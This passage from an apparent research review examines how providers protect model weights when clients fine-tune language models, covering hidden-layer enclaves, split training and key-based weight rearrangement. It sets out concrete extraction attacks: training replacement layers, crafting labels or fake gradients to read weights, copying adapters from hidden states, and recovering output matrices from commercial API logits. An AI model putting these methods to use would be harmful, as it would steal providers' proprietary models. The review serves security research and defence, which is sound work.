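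The attacker's compute budget should be set as a share of the compute used for pretraining, and the test should cover several budgets, since an attack that fails at 0.1% might succeed at 5%. Within each budget, the attacker should be free to train every weight, add layers, rescale the weights and choose the training method. Rosati and colleagues' results show that testing with a fixed attack procedure can make a model look more resistant than it is.

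Researchers should also let the attacker use public models, either as teachers or as an alternative starting point. They can run the best attack twice with the same data and budget, once with the provider's package and once without it. The difference measures how much the package helped the attacker. If the attacker needs 2% of the pretraining computation to reach a certain score with the package and 8% without it, the package has saved three-quarters of the computation. When an open model such as OPT stands in for the secret one, the researchers must keep its original weights, and any models derived from them, away from the attacker.

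The final comparison should include tasks other than the client's own, because a copy that works on many tasks does the provider more harm. It should also measure how often the copy gives the same answers as the original, including the same wrong ones, and compare that rate with how often an unrelated model agrees with the original. These tests can only sample the two models' behaviour. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard, even with both sets of weights, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every pair of networks.

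Researchers could run a first version of this test with modest compute. By the estimate above, one attack on OPT-6.7B with 10 billion tokens would take two days on eight graphics cards, and the same attack on OPT-1.3B would take about a fifth as long.

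## Releasing most layers and hiding a few

A provider can keep only a few layers secret instead of compressing a larger secret block. The client receives all the other layers in their original form and tunes them, while the secret layers run in an enclave on the client's own computers. The data stays on those computers, and the client trains against the real model, so no emulator distorts the gradients. But the client then has exact copies of more than 90% of the weights, so the model is protected only if the rest are hard to replace.

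Researchers have tested this approach by attacking it, which they have not done with emulators. In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose SOLID, which hides the first one or two layers, and attack it on five models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. They compare it with DarkneTZ, which Mo and colleagues designed for small networks in 2020. DarkneTZ protects layers at the output end, and in this comparison it hides only the last transformer layer. Putting the whole model into the enclave would reveal less, but Huang and colleagues consider that too slow for large models.

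### Tuning around a secret block

The enclave runs the secret layers on each example and outputs a hidden state, and ordinary graphics cards can run everything after that. The client changes only weights that come after the secret layers, so no gradient has to pass back through those layers and the enclave never runs a backward pass. While the secret layers stay frozen, each example also produces the same hidden state every time, so the client can store it and skip the enclave on later passes over the data.

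Hiding layers at the output end is less convenient because the loss depends on them directly, so the enclave has to receive a hidden state, compute the output and send back a gradient at every training step.

Either way, the client collects matching inputs and outputs of the secret block as a by-product of tuning, and it can use them for an attack.

### Training replacements for the secret layers

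The attacker in these experiments knows the architecture of the secret layers and can run the model on any text. It fills the gap with layers of the right shape but random weights, and trains on 51,000 examples. Half are exam questions from the training set of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and half are instructions from Alpaca. Huang and colleagues tried three ways of training:

- FT-all trains the new layers and the released ones together to reproduce the full model's answers.
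- FT-closed has the same target but changes only the new layers.
- SEM trains the new layers to reproduce the hidden states that leave the enclave.

They tested each copy on sixteen benchmarks, divided its scores by the original model's, and averaged the results to get the average distillation ratio. The table gives this ratio as a percentage for FT-all. Phi-2 is a small model from Microsoft.

| Model | Layers that SOLID hides | SOLID | Last layer hidden | Everything hidden |
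|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | First 2 of 80 | 21.9 | 77.9 | 22.8 |
| Llama2-7B | First of 32 | 25.3 | 86.5 | 25.9 |
| Mistral-7B | First of 32 | 22.5 | 73.7 | 22.8 |
| Phi-2 | First 2 of 32 | 23.9 | 88.9 | 22.4 |

Hiding only the last layer clearly fails to protect the model. The copy of Llama2-7B scored 110% of the original's result on MMLU, probably because half of its training examples were questions of that kind. The other two attacks gave similar figures for Llama2-70B, about 78% with the last layer hidden and 22–23% with the first two hidden.

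For Llama2-70B, the table compares two secret layers at the start (2.5% of the parameters) with only one at the end. The number of layers doesn't explain the difference, because in a separate test with two secret layers in each case, the ratio was 21.7% when they came first and 74.9% when they came last.

### Why the first layers are harder to replace

Huang and colleagues also varied the position of a single secret layer in the two 7-billion-parameter models. The figures below are higher than those above because each is the copy's average score divided by the original's, rather than an average of the separate ratios.

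| Secret layer, counting from 0 | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.8 | 26.4 |
| 16 | 36.9 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 51.0 | 29.8 |
| 24 | 68.9 | 42.1 |
| 28 | 80.3 | 48.6 |
| 30 | 86.2 | 64.1 |
| All layers | 31.4 | 26.0 |

The ratio stays flat up to about layer 14 in Llama2-7B and about layer 24 in Mistral-7B, and then climbs. The provider has much less choice about which layers to hide in the two smallest models. In Phi-2, hiding the first pair of layers gave a ratio of 29.2%, but hiding the second pair gave 55.9%. Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

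The likely reason is that every released layer was trained on the hidden states that the original layers before it produce. A random first layer corrupts the input to every later layer. If the random layer is near the end, most of the model still works, and the attacker only has to relearn how to get from a good hidden state to the next token.

The loss before any attack training fits this explanation. With layer 0 randomised, Llama2-7B has a loss of 11.11, which is worse than the 10.4 it would get by giving all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability. With layer 30 randomised, the loss is 3.06.

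SOLID uses this starting loss, which Huang and colleagues call distillation difficulty, to decide how many layers to hide. The provider randomises the first layer, then the first two, and so on, until the loss is within 5% of its value with every layer randomised. For Llama2-7B that value is 11.19, so the threshold is 10.63, and hiding the first layer alone is enough.

The rule takes little compute because the provider doesn't have to simulate any attacks. But it measures only where the attacker starts, and Rosati and colleagues' results on tamper resistance show that an attacker can still recover quickly from a bad starting point. Huang and colleagues justify the rule by assuming that training barely changes the weights of a large model, which amounts to assuming a weak attack. In their experiments, the rule predicted the outcome well for the larger models but not for OPT-350M, a much smaller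 one, where hiding layers in the middle worked best.

Hiding part of the first layer was not enough to protect Llama2-7B. When only that layer's four attention matrices (about 1% of the model) were secret, the copy recovered 56.3% of the original's average score, compared with 29.5% when the whole layer was secret. For Mistral-7B, hiding 100 million parameters (less than one full layer) reduced the share recovered to about 26%, the same as hiding everything.

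### What hiding more layers costs the client

The client loses almost no performance when so few layers are hidden. After tuning on code, Llama2-70B scored 44.6% with everything released, 44.0% with its first two layers hidden, 42.4% with its last two hidden, and 24.9% when fully hidden. Results in mathematics, medicine, law and finance were similarly close to those of the fully released model.

The cost rises quickly after that, at least for Llama2-7B on GSM-8K, the school math test:

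| Secret layers | Accuracy after tuning, % |
|---|---|
| None | 29.3 |
| First | 29.0 |
| First 5 | 21.8 |
| First 9 | 21.5 |
| All | 20.3 |

Hiding five layers removed most of the gain from tuning, although the client could still train the other 27. The drop is surprisingly steep, and different training settings might have reduced it. Phi-2 lost about half of its gain when its first six layers were hidden, but its full gain was less than two points. If other models behave similarly, a provider that doubts whether hiding one or two layers is enough cannot hide several more without losing much of the gain from tuning.

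### What the theorem proves

Huang and colleagues support the choice of early layers with a theorem about a simplified transformer. Each layer adds to every token's vector a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors:

φ(X) = X + softmax(scores) · X

The model in the proof has no per-token networks and no matrices that transform the vectors before the averaging. Each layer doubles the part that all tokens share, while the differences between tokens grow by a factor of at most 1 + β, where β is less than 1 and depends on a bound on the size of the weights. After infinitely many layers, the differences are negligible compared with the shared part. Every token then has the same vector, up to scale, so the model can no longer distinguish between the tokens.

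The theorem concerns an infinitely deep model with one secret layer, a fraction α of the way through. The attacker has every other layer exactly and draws the replacement's weights from a continuous random distribution. The critical depth is

α\* = log₂(2 / (1 + β))

or about 0.415 if β is 0.5. If the secret layer comes before α\*, the copy's output collapses in this way with probability one. If it comes later, there is at least one model whose copy does not collapse on some input, whatever the replacement weights.

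The theorem has little bearing on a real attack. It doesn't bound the number of examples or the amount of computation an attacker would need, or the score of a copy with 32 or 80 layers. The random distribution could also be concentrated very close to the true weights, so the theorem would predict the same collapse for a copy that was correct to nine decimal places. By the same growth rates, the original model also collapses on any input whose token vectors don't sum to zero, so the collapse cannot distinguish a bad copy from a good one. The case for hiding early layers therefore rests on the experiments.

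### What a ratio of 22 percent means

The attacker recovered almost nothing of the model despite a distillation ratio of 22%, because answers that are right by chance raise the ratio. PIQA, for example, asks which of two methods would work for an everyday task. The copy of Llama2-70B got 50.5% of the questions right, about the same as guessing, but the original scored 80.7%, so the ratio on PIQA is 62.6%. The copy scored zero on code and practically zero on mathematics.

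Eight of the seventeen scores behind the average come from multiple-choice tests. A program that guessed on those and scored zero on everything else would get an average ratio of 23.0% for Llama2-70B, slightly higher than the attacker's copy. For OPT-350M, which is barely better than guessing on many of the tests, the ratio is 61% even with every layer hidden. A fairer measure would subtract the guessing score from both the copy's score and the original's before dividing.

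The average ratio can also be low when a client has successfully stolen the one ability it wanted. With layer 16 of Llama2-7B secret, the average ratio was 36.9%, not far above the 31.4% for a fully hidden model, but the copy scored 43.2% on MMLU, almost as much as the original's 45.8%.

The results show that SOLID protects a model as well as hiding all of it does, but only against an attacker who starts from random weights and has little data. Nobody can train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 51,000 examples, so the attack on the fully hidden model was bound to fail. A real attacker would start from the best open model available and train it on the hidden model's answers. Both attacks produced models that scored no better than guessing, so the comparison cannot show which design would better resist a stronger attack.

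The attack used far fewer training tokens than the 10 billion a client might use to retrain an emulator, as described in the previous section. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so training took at most 78 million tokens for Llama2-70B (three passes over the attack set) and 131 million for the smaller models (five passes).

Huang and colleagues tested larger attack sets on Llama2-7B. Going from 51,000 to 500,000 examples raised SOLID's ratio only from 25.3% to 25.8%, while the ratio with the last layer hidden rose from 86.5% to 96.9%. This is evidence that moderately more data doesn't help against SOLID, but a model can stay at guessing level for a long time before it starts to learn. Meta trained the same architecture from random weights on about two trillion tokens, and that model would also have shown little progress after its first half-million examples.

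The failure of SEM is harder to explain, because its task looks much easier. The first layer of Llama2-7B has about 202 million weights, and each token gives the attacker 4,096 output values, so roughly 50,000 tokens would supply as many values as there are unknown weights. The attack set had far more tokens than that. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee that training will find a solution, and much of the data may be redundant. But Xie and colleagues' client copied a small secret adapter from the hidden states of just 32 examples. SEM's 25.0% may therefore be due as much to the training settings as to the difficulty of the layer.

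An attacker could also choose its inputs and solve for the weights piece by piece. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) applies this approach to the general type of per-token network that Llama 2 uses. Its procedure for the first layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, begins with about 9.4 million queries, answered in 64-bit precision, and uses the true weights only to check the result. SOLID's secret layer is a harder target because attention comes before the per-token network, so the client cannot query that network separately. The enclave could also return less precise numbers. Still, Huang and colleagues' three attacks all rely on ordinary training, so their results do not measure resistance to this kind of attack.

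### When the released part is public anyway

Attacks on a secret output layer are older than SOLID. In *Grey-Box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (2021), Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues studied text classifiers that consist of a public encoder and one private classification layer. If the provider leaves the encoder unchanged, the attacker can compute the input to the private layer itself. The logits are then

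z = hW + b

with the input h known and only W and b secret. If h has 768 numbers, 769 suitable inputs are enough to solve for both, provided that the service returns logits. Probabilities also work, since they determine the logits up to a constant that doesn't affect the answers. The researchers found that a small number of ordinary-looking queries gave a very faithful copy. Fine-tuning the encoder makes the attack harder, because the attacker no longer knows h exactly.

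*Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aims to make the private part of the model harder to copy while keeping the encoder public. In its image-classification service, the client runs the encoder, encrypts the output and sends it to the provider, which applies a small private predictor to the encrypted output. The provider hasn't changed the encoder, so releasing it reveals none of the provider's own weights.

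The attacker sends images to the model and trains a copy on the probabilities it returns. The original model scored 95.5% on Caltech101, a set of pictures in 101 categories. The table shows the copy's accuracy after 6,400 queries.

| What the attacker reuses | Accuracy of the copy, % |
|---|---|
| The public encoder as a starting point, with all weights trainable | 85.7 |
| The public encoder, frozen | 83.4 |
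| The encoder and Gecko's exact way of compressing its features, both frozen | 55.8 |

Following the released design more closely didn't help the attacker, but 85.7% is still a fairly successful theft through ordinary queries.

The choice of features sent to the private predictor greatly affected how well copies scored. Gecko collects features from 52 places in the encoder and compresses those from each place to 2,000 numbers, for a total of 104,000. When Wei and colleagues used only the encoder's final features, at about the same total size, copies scored 19 to 27 points higher for budgets of 200 to 5,000 queries.

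However, Gecko's predictor in these tests is a single linear layer, so the equation-solving attack should apply to it too. The attack would need about 104,000 suitable images instead of 769, and somewhat more to average out the small errors that the encryption introduces. The tests stopped at 6,400 images. Gecko's large input may therefore slow extraction without preventing it.

In another experiment, closer to SOLID, they released most of a private image classifier and protected only some neurons in its first two layers. At 5,000 queries, the attacker's copy was 43 to 44 points more accurate than when the whole model was secret. The released part was useless on its own but gave the attacker a much better starting point. Huang and colleagues' attack on Llama2-7B likewise recovered much more when only part of the first layer was secret. So hiding part of a model near its input doesn't automatically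 protect it.

### Releasing every weight but not the arrangement

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, release every weight but keep secret a key for rearranging some of them. The model works as an ordinary language model as released. The key lists pairs of attention heads and pairs of neurons in different layers to swap, involving about 5% of the parameters. Making these swaps turns the released model into a second one with additional abilities.

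The provider has to build this in from the start, because rearranging an ordinary trained model would ruin it. Training has two stages:

1. The provider pretrains both arrangements on public text. The swappable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, and all other weights learn from both. The public arrangement therefore learns to rely less on the swappable weights.
2. The provider fine-tunes the swappable weights on private data, using the keyed arrangement. A penalty keeps the public arrangement's predictions close to what they were before.

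El Feghali and colleagues built models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. In the larger model, the keyed arrangement learned Spanish while the public arrangement did not improve. In the smaller model, the keyed arrangement memorised all 400 invented biographies in a test set, and the public arrangement could recall none. Pretraining the second arrangement can add as little as 5% to the computation, and the key for the larger model is only about 13 kilobytes.

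In one attack on the smaller model, they fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the biographies. After 100 passes, the model still could not recall any of the other half. Models that had never contained the biographies did equally well on the half used for training, so the locked knowledge gave this attacker no advantage. This is a clean test for leaked facts but weaker evidence about general abilities, which an attacker could teach the public arrangement with their own data.

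Another attacker, who knew part of the key, recovered almost nothing until it had more than 90% of the swaps. But this test used random subsets of the key and measured only how accurately the model recalled the facts. If the loss on suitable text fell a little with each correct swap, an attacker could search for the swaps one by one. The sizes of the weights already give a partial clue to which ones are swappable. El Feghali and colleagues list structured searches among the attacks they did not try, and they offer no cryptographic proof of security.

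For client-side tuning, this design would protect only the locked abilities. The client could tune the public arrangement freely, but it would also have all of that model's weights. If the client needed the locked abilities, it would have to tune the keyed arrangement. The provider would then have to keep both the key and the rearranged weights inside an enclave, because anyone who saw the rearranged weights could work out the key by comparing them with the released ones. The enclave would have to run the complete model, or at least every layer containing swapped parts, so a small key would not by itself make the protected computation small.

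## Splitting each training step between client and provider

An enclave puts the secret layers on the client's computers and relies on the hardware to hide them. In split training, those layers stay on the provider's machines, and the client and provider carry out each training step together. The client trains its own layers against the real model without receiving the secret weights or a compressed substitute. But the provider computes every reply from the secret weights, and the client receives many replies during fine-tuning.

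### One training step

*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to divide the model. In a two-part split, the client holds the first layers and the provider holds the rest. The client sends its hidden states and the correct answers to the provider, which computes the loss and returns the gradient with respect to those hidden states. This suits language models poorly because the correct answers are the client's own text shifted by one token, so sending them reveals that text. In a three-part or U-shaped split, the client also holds the last layers and keeps the correct answers. As in Jin and colleagues' protocol, the client sends the hidden states h₁ to the secret block and receives h₂, then computes the loss, sends ∂L/∂h₂ and receives ∂L/∂h₁.

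The U-shaped split doubles the traffic, which is already heavy. Shi and colleagues tuned OPT-1.3B this way on PIQA, with two layers at each end, and measured 326 gigabytes of communication. Roughly half of that goes to the client, or about 40 billion numbers at four bytes each, while the 20 secret layers contain about one billion weights. As with SOLID's secret layer, this much data doesn't guarantee a successful copy, but the provider can't assume that the client sees too little to make one.

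Few researchers have studied the risk that a client could copy the provider's layers. Liu and colleagues sort attacks on split training into seven kinds, none of which involves such copying. *PrivTune* argues that the full model is harder to reconstruct from split training than from an emulator. This is plausible, but the paper tests only attacks on the client's data.

### What one gradient gives away

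The simplest leak appears in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018). For a linear function f(x) = w·x, the gradient with respect to the input is

∂f/∂x = w

so a single gradient is the complete set of weights.

In a two-part split, the client receives the gradient of the loss, not of f, but this hardly protects w. If the loss is ½(f − y)², the gradient is (f − y)w. The client can send the same input again with a different answer y′ and subtract the second reply from the first:

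(f − y)w − (f − y′)w = (y′ − y)w

The client chose both answers, so it can divide by y′ − y and obtain w without seeing a prediction. The same method works on a final classification layer with logits z = hW. Changing the label from one class to another changes the gradient by the difference between those two classes' columns of W. With ten classes, ten replies for one input reveal all these differences, and the probabilities depend on W only through them.

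A client in a U-shaped split computes ∂L/∂h₂ itself, so it can probe the block more directly by sending a made-up gradient instead. If the secret block were a single matrix M, a client that sent a vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere would get back column j of M. With a real block, it would get one row of the Jacobian, which describes the block only near that particular input. Sending a made-up gradient breaks the protocol, but the provider would have difficulty noticing because it cannot check the gradient without the answers.

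Milli and colleagues extend the result to networks with one layer of h neurons:

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

Each neuron is active on one side of a plane and zero on the other, and the gradient is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the active neurons. The gradient therefore stays constant until x crosses a plane, then changes by one neuron's wᵢAᵢ, up to sign. The attack searches along a random line for these jumps, recovers one neuron from each, and then uses the values of f to determine the signs. The number of queries grows in proportion to h log h and does not depend on the input width. An attacker who sees only outputs needs a number of queries at least proportional to h times the input width.

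The proof assumes that the vectors Aᵢ are linearly independent, so the network can't have more neurons than input numbers. The per-token network in a transformer normally has more. Milli and colleagues also left three-layer networks as an open question. In a deeper network, each jump mixes one neuron's weights with those of other layers, so an attacker can no longer recover them separately and usually has to train a copy, though gradients still help with that. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, a copy of a small digit classifier reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. For two larger image classifiers, copying with gradients took about a tenth as many queries.

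### Copying the hidden layers of an image classifier

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, tested such copying in a two-part split with many clients. The attacker is a client that knows the exact weights of the first layers, and the architecture and loss function of the secret ones. The provider returns gradients but no predictions, because existing attacks easily succeed when it returns both. With two million queries, one attack copied five hidden layers using only random noise as input.

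The target was VGG-11, an 11-layer network that classifies CIFAR-10 images with 91.9% accuracy. Li and colleagues tried three families of attack:

- **Crafted inputs.** The attacker starts from random pixels and uses the provider's gradients to change them until the loss for a chosen label is low. It then trains replacement layers on the resulting images. In a variant, it trains a generator network to produce them.
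- **Gradient matching.** The attacker trains replacement layers to return the same gradients as the provider. It sends each image with different labels, which is the trick that worked on the linear layer above.
- **Training from the known half.** The attacker attaches random layers to the real first layers and trains the result on 1,000 of the 50,000 original training images. It doesn't need the provider's gradients, although one variant uses them to refine the labels.

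The table shows the accuracy of the copies, in percent, when the provider fine-tunes an already trained model. The last row shows the accuracy of a model that the attacker trained on the same 1,000 images without the provider's layers.

| Attack | 2 hidden layers | 5 hidden layers | 8 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted inputs | 91.6 | 83.5 | 35.5 |
| Crafted inputs, with a generator | 91.9 | 84.9 | 18.8 |
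| Gradient matching, using CIFAR-100 images | 92.0 | 80.3 | 12.5 |
| Training from the known half | 92.1 | 90.8 | 70.3 |
| Training from the known half, with refined labels | 92.0 | 90.5 | 71.3 |
| No provider layers | 49.6 | 49.6 | 49.6 |

With five hidden layers, the best copy came within 1.1 points of the original and gave the same answer on 94.8% of the test images. The attack depended on the released layers, since the same images without them gave only 49.6%. It used none of the provider's replies, so the result is evidence about the danger of releasing layers, whether or not the provider answers queries.

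Attacks that relied on gradients reached 80% to 85% accuracy without any of the original training images. Accuracy can be higher on other architectures. With five hidden layers of MobileNetV2, gradient matching produced a copy with 91.9% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for the original.

All the attacks weaken as the provider hides more layers, because the attacker has more weights to learn and fewer real layers to build on. With eight hidden layers, the attacker has only the first three, whose outputs are still close to raw pixels. Gradient matching then fails to converge and does little better than random guessing (10%). On harder tasks, it fails with fewer hidden layers. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it scored 68.4% with three hidden layers, close to the original model's 68.6%, but 1.3% with five.

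A language model's secret block may have 20 or more layers, so these attacks would probably fail against it in their present form. But a client in a U-shaped split also sees h₂, which gives it a direct target for training a copy of the block.

### Frozen layers and the L1 defence

The provider's replies are more useful to an attacker when the secret layers are frozen. The same input then produces the same gradient throughout training, so the attacker can fit one copy to every reply it has collected. If the provider keeps updating the secret layers, earlier replies come from weights that have since changed. In Li and colleagues' tests with five hidden layers, gradient matching fell from 80.3% to 12.1% when the provider was training the model from scratch, and crafted inputs fell from 83.5% to 35.6%. Fine-tuning favours the attacker because it usually leaves the secret layers frozen or changes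 them only slightly.

Weights that keep changing during training are not a dependable defence either. *EMGAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a stronger attack on a model still in training. Without any training data, the attack copied five hidden VGG-11 layers with 81.3% accuracy, against 45.5% for the best earlier method.

The 2023 paper proposes a defence that makes the released layers less useful. During training, it adds a penalty to the loss:

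λ · Σ |w|

where the sum covers the client-side weights. This L1 penalty pushes the weights towards zero and limits the features that the client's layers can extract, so a copy that starts from them does worse. With five hidden layers, the lightest penalty lowered the original's accuracy from 91.7% to 90.4% and the copy's from 90.2% to 87.5%. The heaviest lowered them to 85.0% and 76.5%.

The provider therefore loses about half as many points as the attacker. It would also have to apply the penalty before releasing any layers, because a client can keep any unpenalised layers it has already received. The researchers tested the defence only against training from the known half, so the results don't show whether it reduces the leak through gradients.

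### Copying an adapter from hidden states or logits

Xie and colleagues copied the secret LoRA adapter in three tuning protocols. *A Split-and-Privatize Framework for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, SAP, in which the client runs the first layers and the provider runs the rest. PrivTuner runs the model on encrypted data, and SecP-Tuning divides the data into random-looking shares and trains without a backward pass. In the attack, the SAP client sees hidden states, while clients of the other two protocols see only logits.

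The adapter modified two attention matrices in each of the last eight layers of RoBERTa-large. The provider first trained it on up to 4,000 examples, then tuned it for 1,000 steps on the client's 16 examples per class. The table shows the percentage agreement between the client's copy and the final adapter after the client had seen the replies from a single training step. Each step used 32 examples, and for the columns marked "extra" the client added 512 public sentences.

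| Task | Client's own model | SAP, hidden states | PrivTuner, logits | PrivTuner, logits, extra | SecP-Tuning, logits, extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 90.6 | 99.2 | 93.2 | 97.8 | 94.3 |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 92.2 | 99.5 | 93.8 | 98.3 | 94.7 |
| AG News (topic) | 89.8 | 98.6 | 90.0 | 95.3 | 93.9 |
| RTE (entailment) | 72.4 | 93.0 | 66.7 | 87.8 | 82.9 |

The client's own model, trained without the provider's replies, is again the baseline. (Its agreement with SecP-Tuning's adapter is up to 2.5 points lower.) On RTE, the copies beat that baseline and also gave the client a much better model. The copy made from hidden states answered 74.8% of questions correctly, compared with 76.8% for the original and 65.1% for the client's own model.

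Hidden states leak much more than logits because they give the client far more numbers. The adapter has about 131,000 weights. If the provider returns the hidden state of every token, a batch of 32 SST-2 sentences averaging 17 tokens each produces about 540 hidden states of 1,024 numbers, or over half a million values. PrivTuner's logits for the batch and the extra sentences come to about 1,100 numbers. That is far too few for exact extraction of the weights, but functional extraction still worked, and the copy agreed with the original on 97.8% of inputs.

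Sending replies less often wouldn't help much, because a client that used the last 100 steps instead of one improved its agreement by at most 2.5 points. Keeping the classification step on the provider's side would help more. Shen and colleagues specify only that the provider returns the output of its part of the model. If that output were logits, SAP would probably leak about as much as PrivTuner. Xie and colleagues' own protocol, VeilTune, avoids both leaks by keeping the whole training step encrypted.

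The copied adapter is only about 0.04% the size of the public model it was added to, and Huang and colleagues failed to copy even one full secret layer of Llama2-7B. There appears to be no published attack on the most important case for split training, in which the client runs the parts of the model before and after a frozen middle block of many transformer layers.

### What GuardedTuning measures

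Shi and colleagues propose three designs under the name GuardedTuning:

- **Online** is a U-shaped split with two protections for the client's text. Both parties round most of the numbers they send to 8 bits, and an extra term in the loss makes h₁ less closely related to the input.
- **Gradfree** trains only the client's last layers, so no gradient passes through the secret block.
- **Offline** is the design mentioned earlier that trains against an emulator but uses the real block afterwards.

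The table gives averages over four question-answering tasks for OPT-1.3B, which scores 39.1% before tuning. The recovery score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the provider could reconstruct the client's training text.

| Design | Accuracy, % | Recovery score | Original layers the client holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split training without protection | 49.8 | 89.6 | 4 of 24 |
| Online | 49.3 | 36.4 | 4 of 24 |
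| Gradfree | 46.5 | 30.8 | 4 of 24 |
| Offline | 47.2 | No text or hidden states sent during training | 12 of 24 |

Shi and colleagues attack the client's data with strong existing methods, but for the provider's risk they report only the number of shared layers. That number is four for both Online and Gradfree, although the client receives gradients in only one of them, and it doesn't change with the number of replies the client collects.

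Gradfree prevents attacks that need gradients from the secret block. But the client still receives h₂ for every h₁, and Xie and colleagues needed only hidden states to copy their adapter. The 8-bit rounding might slow an attacker down, but the errors could largely average out over many tokens. Offline may be the riskiest of the three for the provider, because the client gets half of the original layers and can later query the real block. The client could then train the emulator to match the real block's outputs.

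### Why the provider can't simply hide more layers

The more layers the provider hides, the fewer the client runs before sending hidden states to the provider, and the easier the client's inputs are to recover. The provider knows the client's layers, at least as they were before tuning, so it can search for text that would produce the hidden states it receives. If the client holds only the embedding layer, the table that turns tokens into vectors, the provider can identify each token by looking up its vector in its own copy of the table.

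Shen and colleagues measured this on a sentiment task with RoBERTa-large, which has 24 transformer layers. The client kept its layers frozen and added no noise.

| Layers the client holds | Tokens the provider recovers, % | Accuracy after tuning, % |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | Up to 100 | About 95.9 |
| Embedding and 2 layers | 80.3 | 95.8 |
| Embedding and 4 layers | 62.2 | 95.7 |
| Embedding and 6 layers | 40.8 | 95.5 |
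| Embedding and 8 layers | 22.9 | 95.2 |

With each step down the table, the provider releases two more layers in exact form. Li and colleagues found the same conflict in VGG-11. Hiding five layers instead of four lowered the copy's accuracy only from 91.0% to 90.2%, but nearly halved the error in the images the server reconstructed, from 0.0217 to 0.0114.

The client could instead add random noise to what it sends, but this makes the tuned model less accurate. With only the embedding layer on the client's side, noise that reduced the share of tokens recovered to 64.5% also reduced accuracy to 88.2%. Six real layers without noise gave the client better privacy and 95.5% accuracy, so the client has good reason to ask for more of the model. The noise doesn't protect the provider, because the client knows which noisy vectors it sent and can match them to the replies.

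Changing its layers and keeping the new weights secret doesn't reliably protect the client either. In *UnSplit*, Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022) showed that a server could reconstruct a client's input images and copy its single layer, knowing only that layer's architecture. On handwritten digits, the copy scored 97.5%, compared with 98% for the original.

Releasing more layers may not protect the client for long. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes an attack on split models during inference, in which the server refines a guessed input until it produces the hidden states that the client sent. The paper cites a proof that different inputs to a language model almost always produce different hidden states. Extra layers therefore make the search harder but don't remove the information needed to recover the input. If a better search method appears, the client loses that protection, and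 the provider cannot take back the layers it released.

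## What queries to the tuned model add

In offsite-tuning, the provider keeps the plug-in model, so the client has to keep sending queries to use it. A layer-dropped emulator contains nothing that the deleted layers computed, but every reply from the plug-in model depends on them. A client that has trained replacements for those layers can use the replies to compare its copy with the original. The client sees only the model's final output, whereas in split training it receives hidden states or gradients directly from the secret block. How much it learns from the queries depends on how much of that output the provider returns.

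### From text to full logits

An interface can return only the model's chosen tokens, or it can also return some of the probabilities or logits behind them. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, distinguish five levels of output for a classifier: the chosen label, the label with its probability, the top few probabilities, all the probabilities, and the raw logits. They note that a label chosen from K options carries at most log₂K bits. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 therefore reveals at most 15.6 bits with each token of plain text. Adding the probabilities of the five most likely tokens gives the client five more numbers per token, and returning the full logits gives 50,000.

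Even a short list of logits contains information beyond the answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 logits were enough to predict, with above-chance accuracy, attributes that the query had not asked about.

### Recovering the output layer from logits

The last step of a language model multiplies the final hidden state h, which has d numbers, by an output matrix W with d rows and one column for each of the v tokens:

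ℓ = hW

Every logit vector ℓ is therefore a weighted sum of the d rows of W, so the logits lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the v-dimensional space, where v is usually many times larger than d.

Take a toy model with four tokens and hidden states of two numbers, where the rows of W are (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1). Three hidden states give these logits:

(1, 2) → (1, 2, 4, −1)

(3, 1) → (3, 1, 7, 2)

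(2, −1) → (2, −1, 3, 3)

The third output is the second minus the first, and any further output would also be a combination of those two. Someone who sees only the logits can conclude that the hidden state has two numbers, although each output has four. In a real model, the number of independent outputs likewise stops growing at d.

From the logits, the observer also learns W up to an unknown d × d matrix. The first two outputs, stacked as rows, equal GW, where G has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). GW can replace W because a model with hidden states hG⁻¹ and output matrix GW produces the same logits.

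Probabilities reveal almost as much. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) prove in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that probabilities are also confined to a d-dimensional space.

### Attacks on commercial models

Finlayson's group and Carlini's used this algebra to attack commercial models at about the same time. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. None of the interfaces returned full logits, but OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the top five tokens and let users raise or lower the logits of tokens they named. Together, these two features were enough to reconstruct the remaining logits.

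| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the last two. Finlayson's group separately estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. The number of independent outputs stopped growing at about 4,600, but the group guessed that the true width was 4,096, because corrupted replies can only raise the count.

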